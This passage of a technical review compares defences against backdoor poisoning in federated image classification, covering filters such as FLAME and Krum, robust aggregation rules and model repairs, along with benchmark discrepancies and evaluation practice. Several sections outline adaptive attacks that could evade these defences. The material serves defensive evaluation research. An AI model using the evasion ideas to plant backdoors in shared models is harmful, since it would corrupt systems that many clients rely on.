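Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that pairing defences closes the gap, which they support with experiments but have not proved. The experiments cover only image classification, and they assume an honest majority and a server with clean data from the same distribution as the clients'.

The theory also assumes that the size of the deviation determines whether each defence works. This assumption fits filters better than norm bounding, which shortens a very long update but still lets it affect the model.

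Whether fine-tuning works may also depend on more than how far an update deviates, because fine-tuning can fail to undo even small changes to neurons that are inactive on clean images. An attacker might therefore look for an update that passes the filter and changes only those neurons.

The experiments may not have included the strongest version of this attack. Fenaux and colleagues argue that an optimal attack on the filter is also optimal against the filter combined with fine-tuning. This holds only if deviation is what matters for both defences, and they don't show that their attacks on the filters are optimal. A stronger test would let the attacker optimise against both defences together.

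### What a combination costs

Adding a second filter can make the server reject more honest updates. If two filters each wrongly reject 10% of honest updates, and their mistakes are independent, the server rejects 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. In practice the mistakes may overlap, because both filters reject the same clients with unusual data. The server then rejects less than 19% of honest updates, but it excludes those clients more consistently.

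The server could reject only the updates that both filters flag. If the filters' mistakes were independent, false alarms would fall to 1%, but two filters that each catch 90% of malicious updates would together catch only 81%. Fine-tuning avoids this problem because it doesn't reject clients, although any filter used with it still makes mistakes. Fenaux and colleagues report no false-alarm rates, so their results don't show how many honest clients the successful combinations excluded.

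With eight malicious clients, an undefended model had a clean accuracy of 84.6%, and the three successful combinations scored 5 to 10 points lower. Fine-tuning did not always cause the drop. It lowered accuracy by about 5 points with FLAME and 4 with Krum, but raised accuracy by 1 point with Multi-Metrics.

The greatest obstacle to combining stages may be the data required. In all three successful combinations, the server must be able to read individual updates and must have clean data, and many federated systems are designed to provide neither. Trusted hardware could run the filters without exposing the updates, but someone would still have to supply the clean data.

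Norm bounding with fine-tuning is easier to use under secure aggregation, since clients can prove the length of their updates. Adding fine-tuning raised the number of malicious clients needed to break norm bounding from one to four out of 20. Controlling a fifth of the clients in every round would be hard in a system with millions of phones, but in a group of 20 hospitals an attacker would need to control only four.

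## How do the classes compare under the same attacks?

Fenaux and colleagues tested their combinations in a system with 20 clients. Other papers use 100 clients or several thousand, poison different shares of the data and attack for different lengths of time, so the papers' figures can't be compared directly. Three recent studies allow a fair comparison because each tests many defences in one system against the same attacks, though the studies disagree about some well-known defences.

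### Filters and robust rules side by side

Dao and colleagues ran their main test on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and sampled ten clients at random each round. The data were moderately non-IID (α = 0.5). They first trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, for 2,000 rounds without attackers, which gave a clean accuracy of 74%. They then switched on the defence for 300 rounds so that training could adjust to it. The malicious clients attacked for the next 300 rounds. Each one, when sampled, poisoned 20 of the 64 images in each training batch.

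The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR), in per cent, over the last 30 rounds of the attack. A3FL and IBA both use optimised triggers. A3FL computes a small patch, while IBA trains a second network to generate the trigger. The table lists norm bounding as a robust rule, as Dao and colleagues do.

| Defence | Class | Fixed pattern | Edge case | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (FedAvg) | – | 58.2 | 46.6 | 96.9 | 100 |
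| Multi-Krum | filter | 12.2 | 35.4 | 60.5 | 100 |
| FLDetector | filter | 51.9 | 41.9 | 93.5 | 100 |
| DeepSight | filter | 68.2 | 49.7 | 96.9 | 100 |
| BackdoorIndicator | filter | 81.6 | 24.4 | 17.2 | 100 |
| FLAME | filter | 84.2 | 58.0 | 99.6 | 100 |
| Krum | robust rule | 5.1 | 32.5 | 31.9 | 100 |
| Robust Learning Rate (RLR) | robust rule | 11.3 | 2.8 | 64.5 | 60.8 |
| Norm bounding | robust rule | 48.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 | 100 |
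| Median | robust rule | 59.5 | 50.7 | 98.9 | 100 |
| RFA | robust rule | 81.0 | 54.0 | 99.4 | 100 |
| Trimmed mean | robust rule | 82.6 | 57.3 | 100 | 100 |
| FoolsGold | robust rule | 86.5 | 14.5 | 100 | 100 |

Neither class is clearly better. Krum did best against the fixed pattern, and Multi-Krum, which uses the same scores but counts as a filter here, came third. How a defence judges updates seems to matter more in this test than when it acts. Seven of the twelve defences, drawn from both classes, left the fixed-pattern ASR above the 58.2% measured for plain averaging with no defence.

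The server learning rate may explain part of that odd result. In a separate test with plain averaging, Dao and colleagues found that a higher rate makes a backdoor take hold faster but also fade faster once the attack stops. They set the rate to 0.1 for every defence that has one, so a rule without one may have applied its whole combined update. The durability figures fit this. After the attack ended, the fixed-pattern backdoor's ASR stayed above 50% for 263 rounds with plain averaging, but only 70 with RFA, 20 with trimmed mean and 6 with the median. These three rules may therefore have had a higher ASR because the model took larger steps rather than because of how they combine updates, though Dao and colleagues don't test this.

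The ranking also depends on when one measures. At the end of the attack, trimmed mean looks worse than plain averaging, but 100 rounds later it looks better.

### One large update or many ordinary ones

All the results so far are for multi-shot attacks. Dao and colleagues also tested a single-shot attack with enlarged updates. The table gives the ASR, in per cent, for both types of attack with the fixed pattern.

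| Defence | Multi-shot, CIFAR-10 | Single-shot, CIFAR-10 | Single-shot, handwritten characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (FedAvg) | 58.2 | 99.4 | 87.6 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 75.8 | 0.6 |
| RLR | 11.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Norm bounding | 48.9 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Median | 59.5 | 49.8 | 0.7 |
| RFA | 81.0 | 23.3 | 0.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| FoolsGold | 86.5 | 100 | 100 |

On CIFAR-10, RLR did well against both attacks and FoolsGold against neither, but several of the other rules ranked differently depending on the attack. Trimmed mean and norm bounding did little against the long attack but stopped the short one completely or almost completely. Both limit extreme updates but have little effect on repeated updates of ordinary size.

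Krum had the opposite result. Dao and colleagues suggest that it selected enlarged updates because they were close to each other, though far from the honest ones. With ten updates in a round, each of Krum's scores includes at least five neighbours, so about five of the updates would have to be malicious for this to work. It isn't clear that so many clients attacked in the same round. If they did, some of their values should also have survived trimmed mean, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

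Krum also did much better on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided among 3,550 writers, where it stopped the single-shot attack. Dao and colleagues' tables only partly support their claim that Krum is reliable against multi-shot attacks and fails against single-shot ones. On FEMNIST, a multi-shot edge-case attack had an ASR of 96.5% with Krum and 91.6% with no defence.

### What a success rate can hide

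In every round, Dao and colleagues gave Multi-Krum the exact number of malicious updates, which a real server wouldn't know, and it rejected that many. Its precision and recall are therefore always equal (both were 83.0% for the fixed pattern). It also raised no false alarms in rounds without an attacker, because the number to reject was zero.

Even with this help, Multi-Krum's ASR against IBA was 100%, although it caught 81.8% of the malicious updates. BackdoorIndicator caught 99.3%, and its ASR was also 100%. The poisoned updates they missed are very unlikely to be the whole reason, because Dao and colleagues found that optimised triggers could reach an ASR of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before the attacker had poisoned anything. Such triggers exploit weaknesses the model already has, which filters cannot remove by rejecting updates.

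The ASR for an optimised trigger therefore reflects both the backdoor and the model's ordinary weakness to that pattern. To separate them, a tester would have to optimise the trigger against a clean model trained with the same defence and subtract its ASR there. Without that baseline, Multi-Krum's 60.5% against A3FL and RLR's 60.8% against IBA are hard to interpret, because both are close to what a trigger might achieve on a clean model.

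BackdoorIndicator has the lowest figure for A3FL, 17.2%, but it seems to have achieved this by rejecting nearly every update. Dao and colleagues calculate precision and recall only for rounds with at least one malicious client. About 15% of the updates in those rounds are malicious, so a filter that rejected every update would have a precision of about 15% and a recall of 100%. BackdoorIndicator had a precision of 12.9% and a recall of 93.5%. On FEMNIST, it rejected 99.1% of honest updates in rounds without an attacker, and clean accuracy was 61.3%, compared with 74.8% for plain averaging.

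RLR's results need similar caution. On FEMNIST, its ASR was 0.2% or less for the fixed pattern, the edge case and A3FL. In a separate test without attackers, Dao and colleagues trained models from scratch with each defence. Clean accuracy was 27.9% with RLR, compared with 73.3% with norm bounding, 68.2% with Krum, 54.1% with the median and 10.2% with FoolsGold. The RLR model they attacked had started from weights trained with plain averaging, so the 27.9% figure doesn't apply to it. Still, the low figure raises the possibility that RLR resisted the backdoor partly by preventing the model from learning much.

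On CIFAR-10, RLR's ASR was low on average but swung widely, possibly because the model was unstable. It reached 100% at some point in every attack, including the edge-case attack, where it averaged 2.8% over the last 30 attack rounds. A model that briefly assigns almost every image to the target class would have an ASR near 100% without responding to the trigger.

The order of the filters changes between datasets too. The table shows the share of malicious updates that each one caught, in per cent.

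| Filter | Fixed pattern, CIFAR-10 | Fixed pattern, FEMNIST | IBA, CIFAR-10 | IBA, FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 83.0 | 26.3 | 81.8 | 0.2 |
| DeepSight | 10.4 | 93.7 | 1.2 | 31.4 |
| FLAME | 11.5 | 69.4 | 11.1 | 1.3 |
| FLDetector | 20.0 | 21.4 | 20.0 | 21.1 |

Multi-Krum was the best detector only on CIFAR-10, although Dao and colleagues call it the best without that limit. On FEMNIST, DeepSight was far better against the fixed pattern, though it rejected about a quarter of honest updates in rounds without an attacker. Dao and colleagues also write that the filters' precision and recall fall to near-random levels against optimised triggers, but Multi-Krum's precision and recall hardly changed on CIFAR-10.

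### Adding repairs to the comparison

In Dao and colleagues' setup, the server has no clean data, and their result tables include no method that repairs the finished model. Lian and colleagues used the same attack to test both repairs and defences that act on the updates.

They also used 100 clients, sampled ten per round and set α to 0.5, but only four clients were malicious and the attack lasted 200 rounds. On CIFAR-10, each malicious client poisoned 5 of the 64 images in a batch and trained for six passes over its data, while honest clients trained for two. The trigger was four short bars in the top left corner. The next table gives averages over five runs, in per cent, for ResNet-18 when all four attackers used the whole trigger.

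| Defence | What it acts on | ASR | Clean accuracy | Malicious updates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.0 | 85.7 | 100 |
| Multi-Krum | updates | 9.4 | 84.5 | 5.2 |
| FLTrust | updates | 20.6 | 86.5 | 63.5 |
| FLAME | updates | 27.7 | 81.5 | 21.8 |
| Clipping with noise | updates | 71.5 | 86.6 | 100 |
| Neural Cleanse | finished model | 20.9 | 79.2 | 100 |
| Fine-pruning | finished model | 85.6 | 80.4 | 100 |
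| Fine-tuning | finished model | 86.0 | 80.5 | 100 |

The differences within each group are again larger than any difference between the groups. A defence that repairs the model might cut the attack success rate (ASR) by three quarters or hardly at all.

FLTrust and the repairs all used the same 100 clean images, so the table also compares the effect of using those images at different stages. FLTrust and Neural Cleanse reduced the ASR by almost the same amount, but clean accuracy was about seven points higher with FLTrust. However, FLTrust has to run in every round and can't be used with secure aggregation, whereas an operator who discovers the problem late can still try Neural Cleanse.

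The poor results for fine-pruning and fine-tuning are probably due more to the small dataset than to the methods. The server fine-tuned for only five passes over 100 images, whereas Fenaux and colleagues used 100 passes over 2,000 images. Fine-pruning also stopped removing neurons once clean accuracy had fallen by more than one point, while Liu and colleagues allowed four. Both methods lowered accuracy by about five points here, which is a large loss for so little protection.

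Multi-Krum did very well, but the setting again favoured it. It discarded two updates in every round. With four malicious clients among 100, a round of ten includes more than two of them less than 1% of the time, so Multi-Krum could nearly always reject every malicious update. A round contains an average of 0.4 malicious updates, so Multi-Krum also discarded an average of at least 1.6 honest updates per round. Clean accuracy fell by only about a point, but that average doesn't show whether it fell further for clients with unusual data.

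FLTrust accepted most malicious updates, in the sense that it gave them weights above zero, but it limited their influence. The share of accepted updates is therefore a poor substitute for the attack success rate (ASR).

Clipping with noise did badly because the noise had to be weak. Lian and colleagues set the norm limit at the median norm of honest updates and chose a noise standard deviation of 0.0005 to keep the loss of clean accuracy below one point. Doubling the standard deviation lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points, and multiplying it by ten lowered accuracy by 16.1 points.

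On the simpler images of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Multi-Krum, FLAME and FLTrust all kept the ASR below 3%. Clipping with noise reduced it to 0.4% on MNIST but only to 66.2% on Fashion-MNIST, so a test on MNIST alone would not have shown the difference.

A small change to the trigger also made repair less effective. When Lian and colleagues moved the four bars to the corners of the image, the ASR after Neural Cleanse rose from 20.9% to 35.4%. When each attacker also trained on just one of the corner bars, it rose to 58.4%. They did not establish why the corner triggers are harder to remove. They found no model in which a single bar still worked after the repair had disabled the whole trigger.

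### When every client takes part

In FLPoison, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, every client joins every round, so the number of malicious updates never changes. This suits defences that have to assume how many updates are malicious.

Zhang and colleagues found that a fixed pattern, one of the simplest backdoor attacks they tested, was the most effective. Averaged over the defences on CIFAR-10, it had an ASR of 74.2%, compared with 63.3% for a distributed pattern, 57.3% for model replacement, 40.5% for an edge-case attack and 25.5% for Neurotoxin. They attribute this to tuning, since the more elaborate attacks have settings that need adjusting for each dataset. If a defence stops Neurotoxin in such a test, the attack may have been badly tuned.

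The table gives the average ASR, in per cent, against selected defences on MNIST when clients train for several steps per round. The averages cover six backdoor attacks and one attack that changes labels without a trigger, so they don't measure backdoors alone.

| Defence | IID data | Non-IID data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9 | 75.7 |
| FLAME | 6.3 | 40.3 |
| Multi-Krum | 19.0 | 54.6 |
| Krum | 20.0 | 45.8 |
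| FLTrust | 21.0 | 13.8 |
| DeepSight | 23.5 | 54.0 |
| Median | 59.4 | 49.7 |
| FoolsGold | 76.0 | 35.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.7 | 60.7 |
| RFA | 85.6 | 64.5 |
| Norm bounding | 91.0 | 68.3 |
| CRFL | 92.0 | 75.8 |

FLAME, Krum, Multi-Krum and DeepSight all did well on IID data and much worse on non-IID data, as expected, because they rely on honest clients being alike. FLTrust didn't get worse, but Zhang and colleagues gave its server clean data from the same distribution as the clients'. FoolsGold improved on the non-IID data, but its average clean accuracy there was 24.8%, which makes the improvement less impressive.

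Norm bounding and CRFL made almost no difference on IID data. Both depend heavily on their settings, so this doesn't show that they can't work.

Zhang and colleagues also name Krum, Multi-Krum and FLAME among the better defences on CIFAR-10, but Dao and colleagues found the opposite for FLAME.

### Why do FLAME's results differ?

The studies conflict most clearly on FLAME. With a fixed trigger on CIFAR-10, the ASR under FLAME was 84.2% in one study and 27.7% in another, although both used ResNet-18, 100 clients, ten clients per round and the same α. The table lists the main documented differences.

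| | Dao and colleagues | Lian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious clients | 10 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
| Length of the attack | 300 rounds | 200 rounds |
| Poisoned images in a batch of 64 | 20 | 5 |
| Local training by malicious clients | given only in the code | 6 passes (honest clients: 2) |
| Server learning rate | 0.1 for defences that have one | plain averaging, with no lower rate mentioned |
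| ASR without a defence | 58.2% | 87.0% |
| Malicious updates that FLAME rejected | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| ASR with FLAME | 84.2% | 27.7% |

FLAME did better in Lian and colleagues' test because its filter was better at detecting the attack. A weaker attack can't explain the result, since theirs was the stronger of the two when there was no defence. Multiplying the expected number of malicious updates by the share that FLAME accepted gives about 17 accepted updates in their test and about 265 in Dao and colleagues'.

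In Dao and colleagues' test, only 4.1% of the updates FLAME rejected were malicious, which is worse than the roughly 15% expected from rejecting updates at random. The precision and recall imply that FLAME discarded about four of the ten updates in a round with an attacker, and that nearly all of these were honest. That would raise the malicious share of the averaged updates from about 15% to about 23%, which could explain why the ASR was higher with FLAME than without it.

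The causes are less certain, because neither study varied these settings one at a time with FLAME in use. The poisoning rate seems an unlikely cause, since Dao and colleagues' attackers poisoned four times as many images per batch, which should normally make their updates easier to recognise.

The amount of local training is a more plausible explanation. A client that makes six passes over its data moves further from the global model than one that makes two, and its update reflects its own data more strongly. This could well have pushed the malicious updates in Lian and colleagues' test out of FLAME's main cluster.

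The server applies its learning rate after FLAME has filtered the updates, so the rate does not directly affect which updates FLAME rejects in that round. It could still affect later rounds by changing the model that clients train from. It may also help explain why the undefended ASR was lower in Dao and colleagues' test, where there were more malicious updates but each would have moved the model less.

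The code may also contain a fault. ResNet-18 has batch-normalisation layers, which keep running averages of the values passing through them. A client sends these averages with its parameters, but they do not come from gradient steps. Lian and colleagues' first implementation passed them through the defences as if they were ordinary parameters. All 20 of their CIFAR-10 runs with FLAME broke down within eight rounds.

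They corrected this by leaving the statistics out of every defence's calculations and averaging them separately over the accepted clients. The figures above come from the corrected runs. The change also had large effects on other defences. The share of malicious updates that FLTrust accepted rose from about 26% to about 60%, and the ASR under Multi-Krum fell.

Dao and colleagues' ResNet-18 also uses batch normalisation, and they don't describe how their version of FLAME handles the statistics. If it includes them in the distances between clients, they could hide the differences that matter. FLAME caught 69.4% of the malicious updates in the fixed-pattern attack on FEMNIST, where the model was LeNet, a small network that normally has no batch normalisation. That result is consistent with this explanation, but the images, the number of clients and the size of each round also differed. Dao and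 colleagues warn that their code may contain errors and that FLAME's clustering is sensitive to its settings.

To find the cause, researchers could run FLAME in both systems without the batch-normalisation statistics and vary only the number of training passes that malicious clients make.

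## Which defences should an evaluation include?

Dao and colleagues implemented 14 attacks and 17 defences. Testing every pair once on a single dataset would take 238 runs. Most researchers instead test a handful of defences and treat the results as evidence about the rest. The strength of that evidence depends on how much the chosen defences differ from each other.

### What a second defence adds

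Suppose an attacker finds a way to make malicious updates point in the same direction as honest ones. The attack will probably get past any filter that compares directions. A researcher who tests it against four such filters and reports four successes has made little more than one observation. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people from one household, and they correct for it with the formula

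$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of defences, ρ is the average correlation between their results, and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of unrelated defences that would be equally informative. In a made-up example, four defences are as informative as about 1.2 unrelated ones if ρ is 0.8, and about 3.1 if ρ is 0.1. The formula is only a rough guide, because testers don't pick defences at random.

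The stage at which two defences act is a useful first guide to how different they are, since a filter works on updates and a repair works on a model. Within a stage, the tester should choose defences that use different signals, such as the length of an update, its direction, or the client's history. The median, trimmed mean and RFA all estimate the middle of the updates. In Dao and colleagues' main test, the attack success rates (ASRs) against these three defences were within seven points of each other for the edge-case attack, but up to 23 points apart for the fixed pattern.

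An evaluation needs more than one defence from each stage, because defences that act at the same stage can perform very differently. In experiments by Lian and colleagues, Neural Cleanse worked much better than fine-pruning, so a tester who had tried only fine-pruning might have concluded that repair was useless.

### How researchers choose

Dao and colleagues chose representative methods with open-source code from each category. Their 17 defences include nine robust aggregation rules and six anomaly detectors, but only one post-aggregation method and one client-side defence. This is partly because they assume the server has no clean data, which rules out most repairs.

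Zhang and colleagues generally chose "highly cited and commonly compared works" for FLPoison. This makes their results easy to relate to earlier papers, but it also favours older defences, which researchers keep testing because others tested them before. A benchmark chosen this way can also include several defences that use the same signal.

Public code can also be wrong. Dao and colleagues found that most attack implementations add the trigger after normalising the image, although a real attacker would have to add it before. They also found that the code for 3DFed, an attack designed to evade defences, contains a version of DeepSight that miscalculates the distances between clusters. This error made DeepSight much worse at detecting malicious updates, so anyone who used that code would have overestimated the attack.

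Papers that propose a new attack or defence tend to have larger gaps. *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (Hao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) proposes an attack that spreads a faint pattern over the whole image and prepares a trigger for every class. This paper, *Defending the Edge* and *FAROS* all describe the three stages. The table shows which existing federated defences each paper tested, using that paper's own labels for the stages.

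| Paper | Before | During | After | Stage left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | FLAME | differential privacy | – | after |
| *Defending the Edge* | FLAME, FoolsGold, DeepSight, FLTrust | Multi-Krum, Robust Learning Rate | – | after |
| *FAROS* | Multi-Krum, Scope | – | weak differential privacy | during |

None of the three covers every stage. *Defending the Edge* also tests Lockdown, which removes some parameters after training, but only in a system with ten clients. The paper lists the need for clean data as a drawback of repairs, although its own defence, FeRA, uses 64 images on the server. Neural Cleanse could have used the same images. *FAROS* describes RFA, trimmed mean and Robust Learning Rate as robust aggregation rules but tests none of them.

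Hao and colleagues also tested three methods that filter noise out of input images, which fall outside the three stages. In their comparison under FLAME, the figures for three older attacks match those in FLAME's original paper to the decimal place, so they probably come from that paper. If so, the contrast between an ASR of 90.9% for the new attack and 0% to 4% for the older ones mixes results from two systems.

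The same gap appears in a larger sample. Lian and colleagues list the defences tested in 19 studies of attacks by several coordinated clients. Five of the studies tested only one defence. One tested 15, but Lian and colleagues don't name them. Of the other 18 studies, only two clearly included a method for repairing or rebuilding the finished model.

### What fifteen papers left out

Choosing good defences is of limited use if the attack's strength is unknown. Lian and colleagues examined 15 peer-reviewed papers from 2021 to 2025, 11 on defences and four on attacks, that use a distributed-pattern attack as a baseline. They deliberately selected well-known papers, so the counts don't show how common each omission is across the field.

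| Information | Papers without it |
|---|---|
| How many clients carry out the attack | 4 of 15 |
| Whether the attackers are forced into rounds or sampled at random | 8 of 15 |
| Whether the attackers enlarge their updates | 14 of 15 |
| A planned test in which the same number of attackers use the whole trigger | 14 of 15 |
| Whether single pieces of the trigger work | 15 of 15 |

Three of the 14 papers without a planned whole-trigger test happen to include a suitable attack in their setup, but they don't present it as a comparison. Four papers, those that introduced FLAME, DeepSight, FreqFed and Lockdown, omit the number of attackers. In the others, the proportion of clients that are attackers ranges from one in 100 to six in ten, so "resists the distributed-pattern attack" can refer to very different levels of attack.

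A defence may look good because the test included few attackers. In Lian and colleagues' experiments, using four or more attackers instead of one raised the average ASR by between 7.5 and 83.4 points, depending on the setting. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed it by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both versions had the same amount of tuning.

The pieces of a trigger matter because a model can learn them as separate triggers. In models trained on pieces, the most effective single piece reached a median of 86% of the whole trigger's attack success rate, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole trigger. A defence could in principle stop the whole trigger but leave a piece working, although this didn't happen in the repair tests.

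They recommend that evaluations of attacks by several clients report:

- the number of attackers, and how many actually take part in each round,
- the number of malicious updates and poisoned examples, the updates' total weight in the average, and the number of trigger pixels,
- a comparison with the same attackers using the whole trigger in the same layout,
- the position of the pieces and the length of the attackers' local training,
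- the ASR of single pieces and combinations of pieces, including after a defence,
- the ASR after a period with only honest clients,
- clean accuracy whenever they report an ASR,
- the share of malicious updates that the defence accepts.

The checklist also includes strong single-client attacks and results for each seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. It omits the share of honest updates rejected and the ASR on an unpoisoned model, both of which are needed to compare defences.

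### Choosing a panel for one system

Suppose a tester wants to know which defences suit an image classifier trained by 100 clients, ten of whom take part in each round. The server can read every update and has 100 clean, labelled images. The tester could proceed as follows:

1. Exclude every defence that needs more information or data than the server has.
2. Sort the rest by stage, and then by signal.
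3. Choose one defence for each signal, preferably one with public code.
4. Reproduce a published result with each defence, to catch mistakes in the code.
5. Pair each defence with an attack designed to defeat it.

This could lead to the following panel. The last column shows whether each choice remains usable if the system adopts secure aggregation.

| Defence | Stage | Reason to include it | Adapted attack | Usable with secure aggregation? |
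|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm bounding | before | limits the length of updates | many updates just within the limit | yes, with proofs of length |
| FLAME | before | compares directions | malicious updates that fill the gap between obvious outliers and honest updates | no |
| FeRA | before | compares how models represent images | updates with added variation but ordinary length | no |
| Median | during | uses the middle value of each parameter | small shifts within the honest spread | no |
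| FoolsGold | during | uses clients' histories | a single malicious client | no |
| FLTrust | during | compares updates with the server's own | updates that also serve the main task | no |
| Fine-pruning | after | removes inactive neurons, then fine-tunes | a backdoor in neurons that the main task uses | yes |
| Neural Cleanse | after | reconstructs the trigger | a trigger spread over the corners of the image | yes |

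Some of these choices are debatable. Multi-Krum could replace FLAME, but the tester would have to decide how many updates it rejects. Testing fine-tuning separately would probably add little, because fine-pruning already includes it and the two had almost the same ASR in Lian and colleagues' test. FeRA is worth including partly because its published results come from its own designers.

The panel should also include a filter combined with a repair, since the two may stop different attacks. FLAME followed by Neural Cleanse seems a reasonable choice, because fine-tuning with only 100 images had so little effect. The adapted attack should try to defeat both at once.

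The baseline is plain averaging with no defence. It needs the same starting model, server learning rate and data as the defended runs, and the server should sample the same clients in the same order. Lian and colleagues paired their runs in this way. If the sampled clients differ between runs, a defence may look better only because the server sampled fewer malicious clients.

The evaluation takes a manageable 150 runs, compared with the 875 that Lian and colleagues planned. Plain averaging and the six defences that act before or during aggregation make seven training setups. Running each with no attack, a fixed pattern and an optimised trigger, with five seeds, takes 7 × 3 × 5 = 105 runs. The repairs can use the finished models from plain averaging. Nine adapted attacks, one for each defence and one for the combination, add 9 × 5 = 45 runs.

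If the system uses secure aggregation, the evaluation must leave out five of the eight defences. Norm bounding and the two repairs remain, but none of them acts during aggregation. RFA does, so it could be added and tested against an attacker who misreports its weight. BaFFLe would add another signal, because it checks the new model on clients' data. The combination would become norm bounding followed by Neural Cleanse.

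If the server has no clean images, FLTrust and both repairs drop out instead, and FeRA would need public images.

### What to report

For every defence and attack, the tester should report whichever of these apply:

- the ASR of the same kind of trigger on an unpoisoned model,
- clean accuracy, with and without an attack,
- the share of malicious updates that the defence accepts,
- the share of honest updates that it rejects, including in rounds with no attacker,
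- the ASR at the end of the attack and after a fixed number of honest rounds,
- the result for each seed as well as the average.

Hao and colleagues' results show why an evaluation should include an unpoisoned model. Their triggers had an average ASR of 88.8% on a poisoned model and 77.4% on an unpoisoned one, so poisoning added only 11.4 points. Even a filter that rejected every malicious update would probably have left an ASR of about 77%.

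Hao and colleagues attribute the 90.9% ASR in their test of FLAME to malicious updates that resemble honest ones. That may be true, but the trigger's effect on an unpoisoned model could account for most of that rate. Knowing how many malicious updates FLAME accepted would help settle the question, but the paper reports only the ASR and clean accuracy.

For triggers like these, it makes sense to add a defence that acts when someone uses the model. NRP, one of the input filters that Hao and colleagues tested, gave only a modest improvement. It reduced the ASR from 88.8% to 72.9%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 90.6% to 86.0%.

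A tester also needs to continue training after the attack stops, to see whether the backdoor fades. Twelve of the 19 attack studies that Lian and colleagues reviewed do not report a period with only honest clients. In one of their tests, on the VGG-11 network, the split trigger scored 5.7 points lower than the whole trigger when the attack ended and 16.5 points lower after 100 rounds with only honest clients.

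An average over seeds can hide that a backdoor succeeds in some runs and fails in others. If the ASR is 95% with two seeds and 3% with the other three, the average is 39.8%, which is far from the result of any run. Five seeds are also few for comparing two defences. If both were equally good, one would still do better with all five seeds 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.25% of the time.

### How tuning can flatter a defence

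Evaluation leakage occurs when researchers use information from the test to set up the method they are testing. Suppose a defence has 20 settings, each with a true ASR of 20%, and chance moves each measured result by about five points. The lowest of the 20 results will typically be about 11%. A researcher who reports that result without testing the setting again on new runs will make the defence look almost twice as good as it is.

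Backdoor tests are especially prone to this because a real server doesn't know the ASR. A researcher who uses the ASR to choose a norm limit or a filter threshold is relying on knowledge of the trigger. Dao and colleagues gave Multi-Krum a similar advantage by supplying the exact number of malicious updates in each round.

The clean images also shouldn't come from the test set, which is where *Defending the Edge* gets FeRA's 64. FeRA doesn't train on them, and 64 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images are too few to affect the scores much directly. FeRA probably benefits more from how closely they match the clients' data. When the server used images from CIFAR-100 instead, the ASR rose slightly and clean accuracy fell from 87.3% to 84.5%. For the panel above, the tester should set aside the 100 clean images before dividing the training data among the clients, and keep the test set for the final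 measurements.

Leakage can also make an attack look more effective than it is. Dao and colleagues report that Neurotoxin used the same dataset to train and test the backdoor.

Lian and colleagues reserved one seed for choosing settings and reported results from five others. They also fixed all settings for their main experiment before starting the reported runs. A tester could go further and choose settings using a different trigger from the one in the final test, or using only quantities a server can measure, such as update lengths and accuracy on its own images.

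Every method also needs the same amount of tuning. Lian and colleagues first chose the length of the attackers' local training by testing the whole trigger. On small networks, the split trigger's ASR was then up to 56 points lower than the whole trigger's. When they chose the best length separately for each version, the split trigger did slightly better. A new defence can gain a similar advantage if researchers tune it carefully but run older defences with their default settings.
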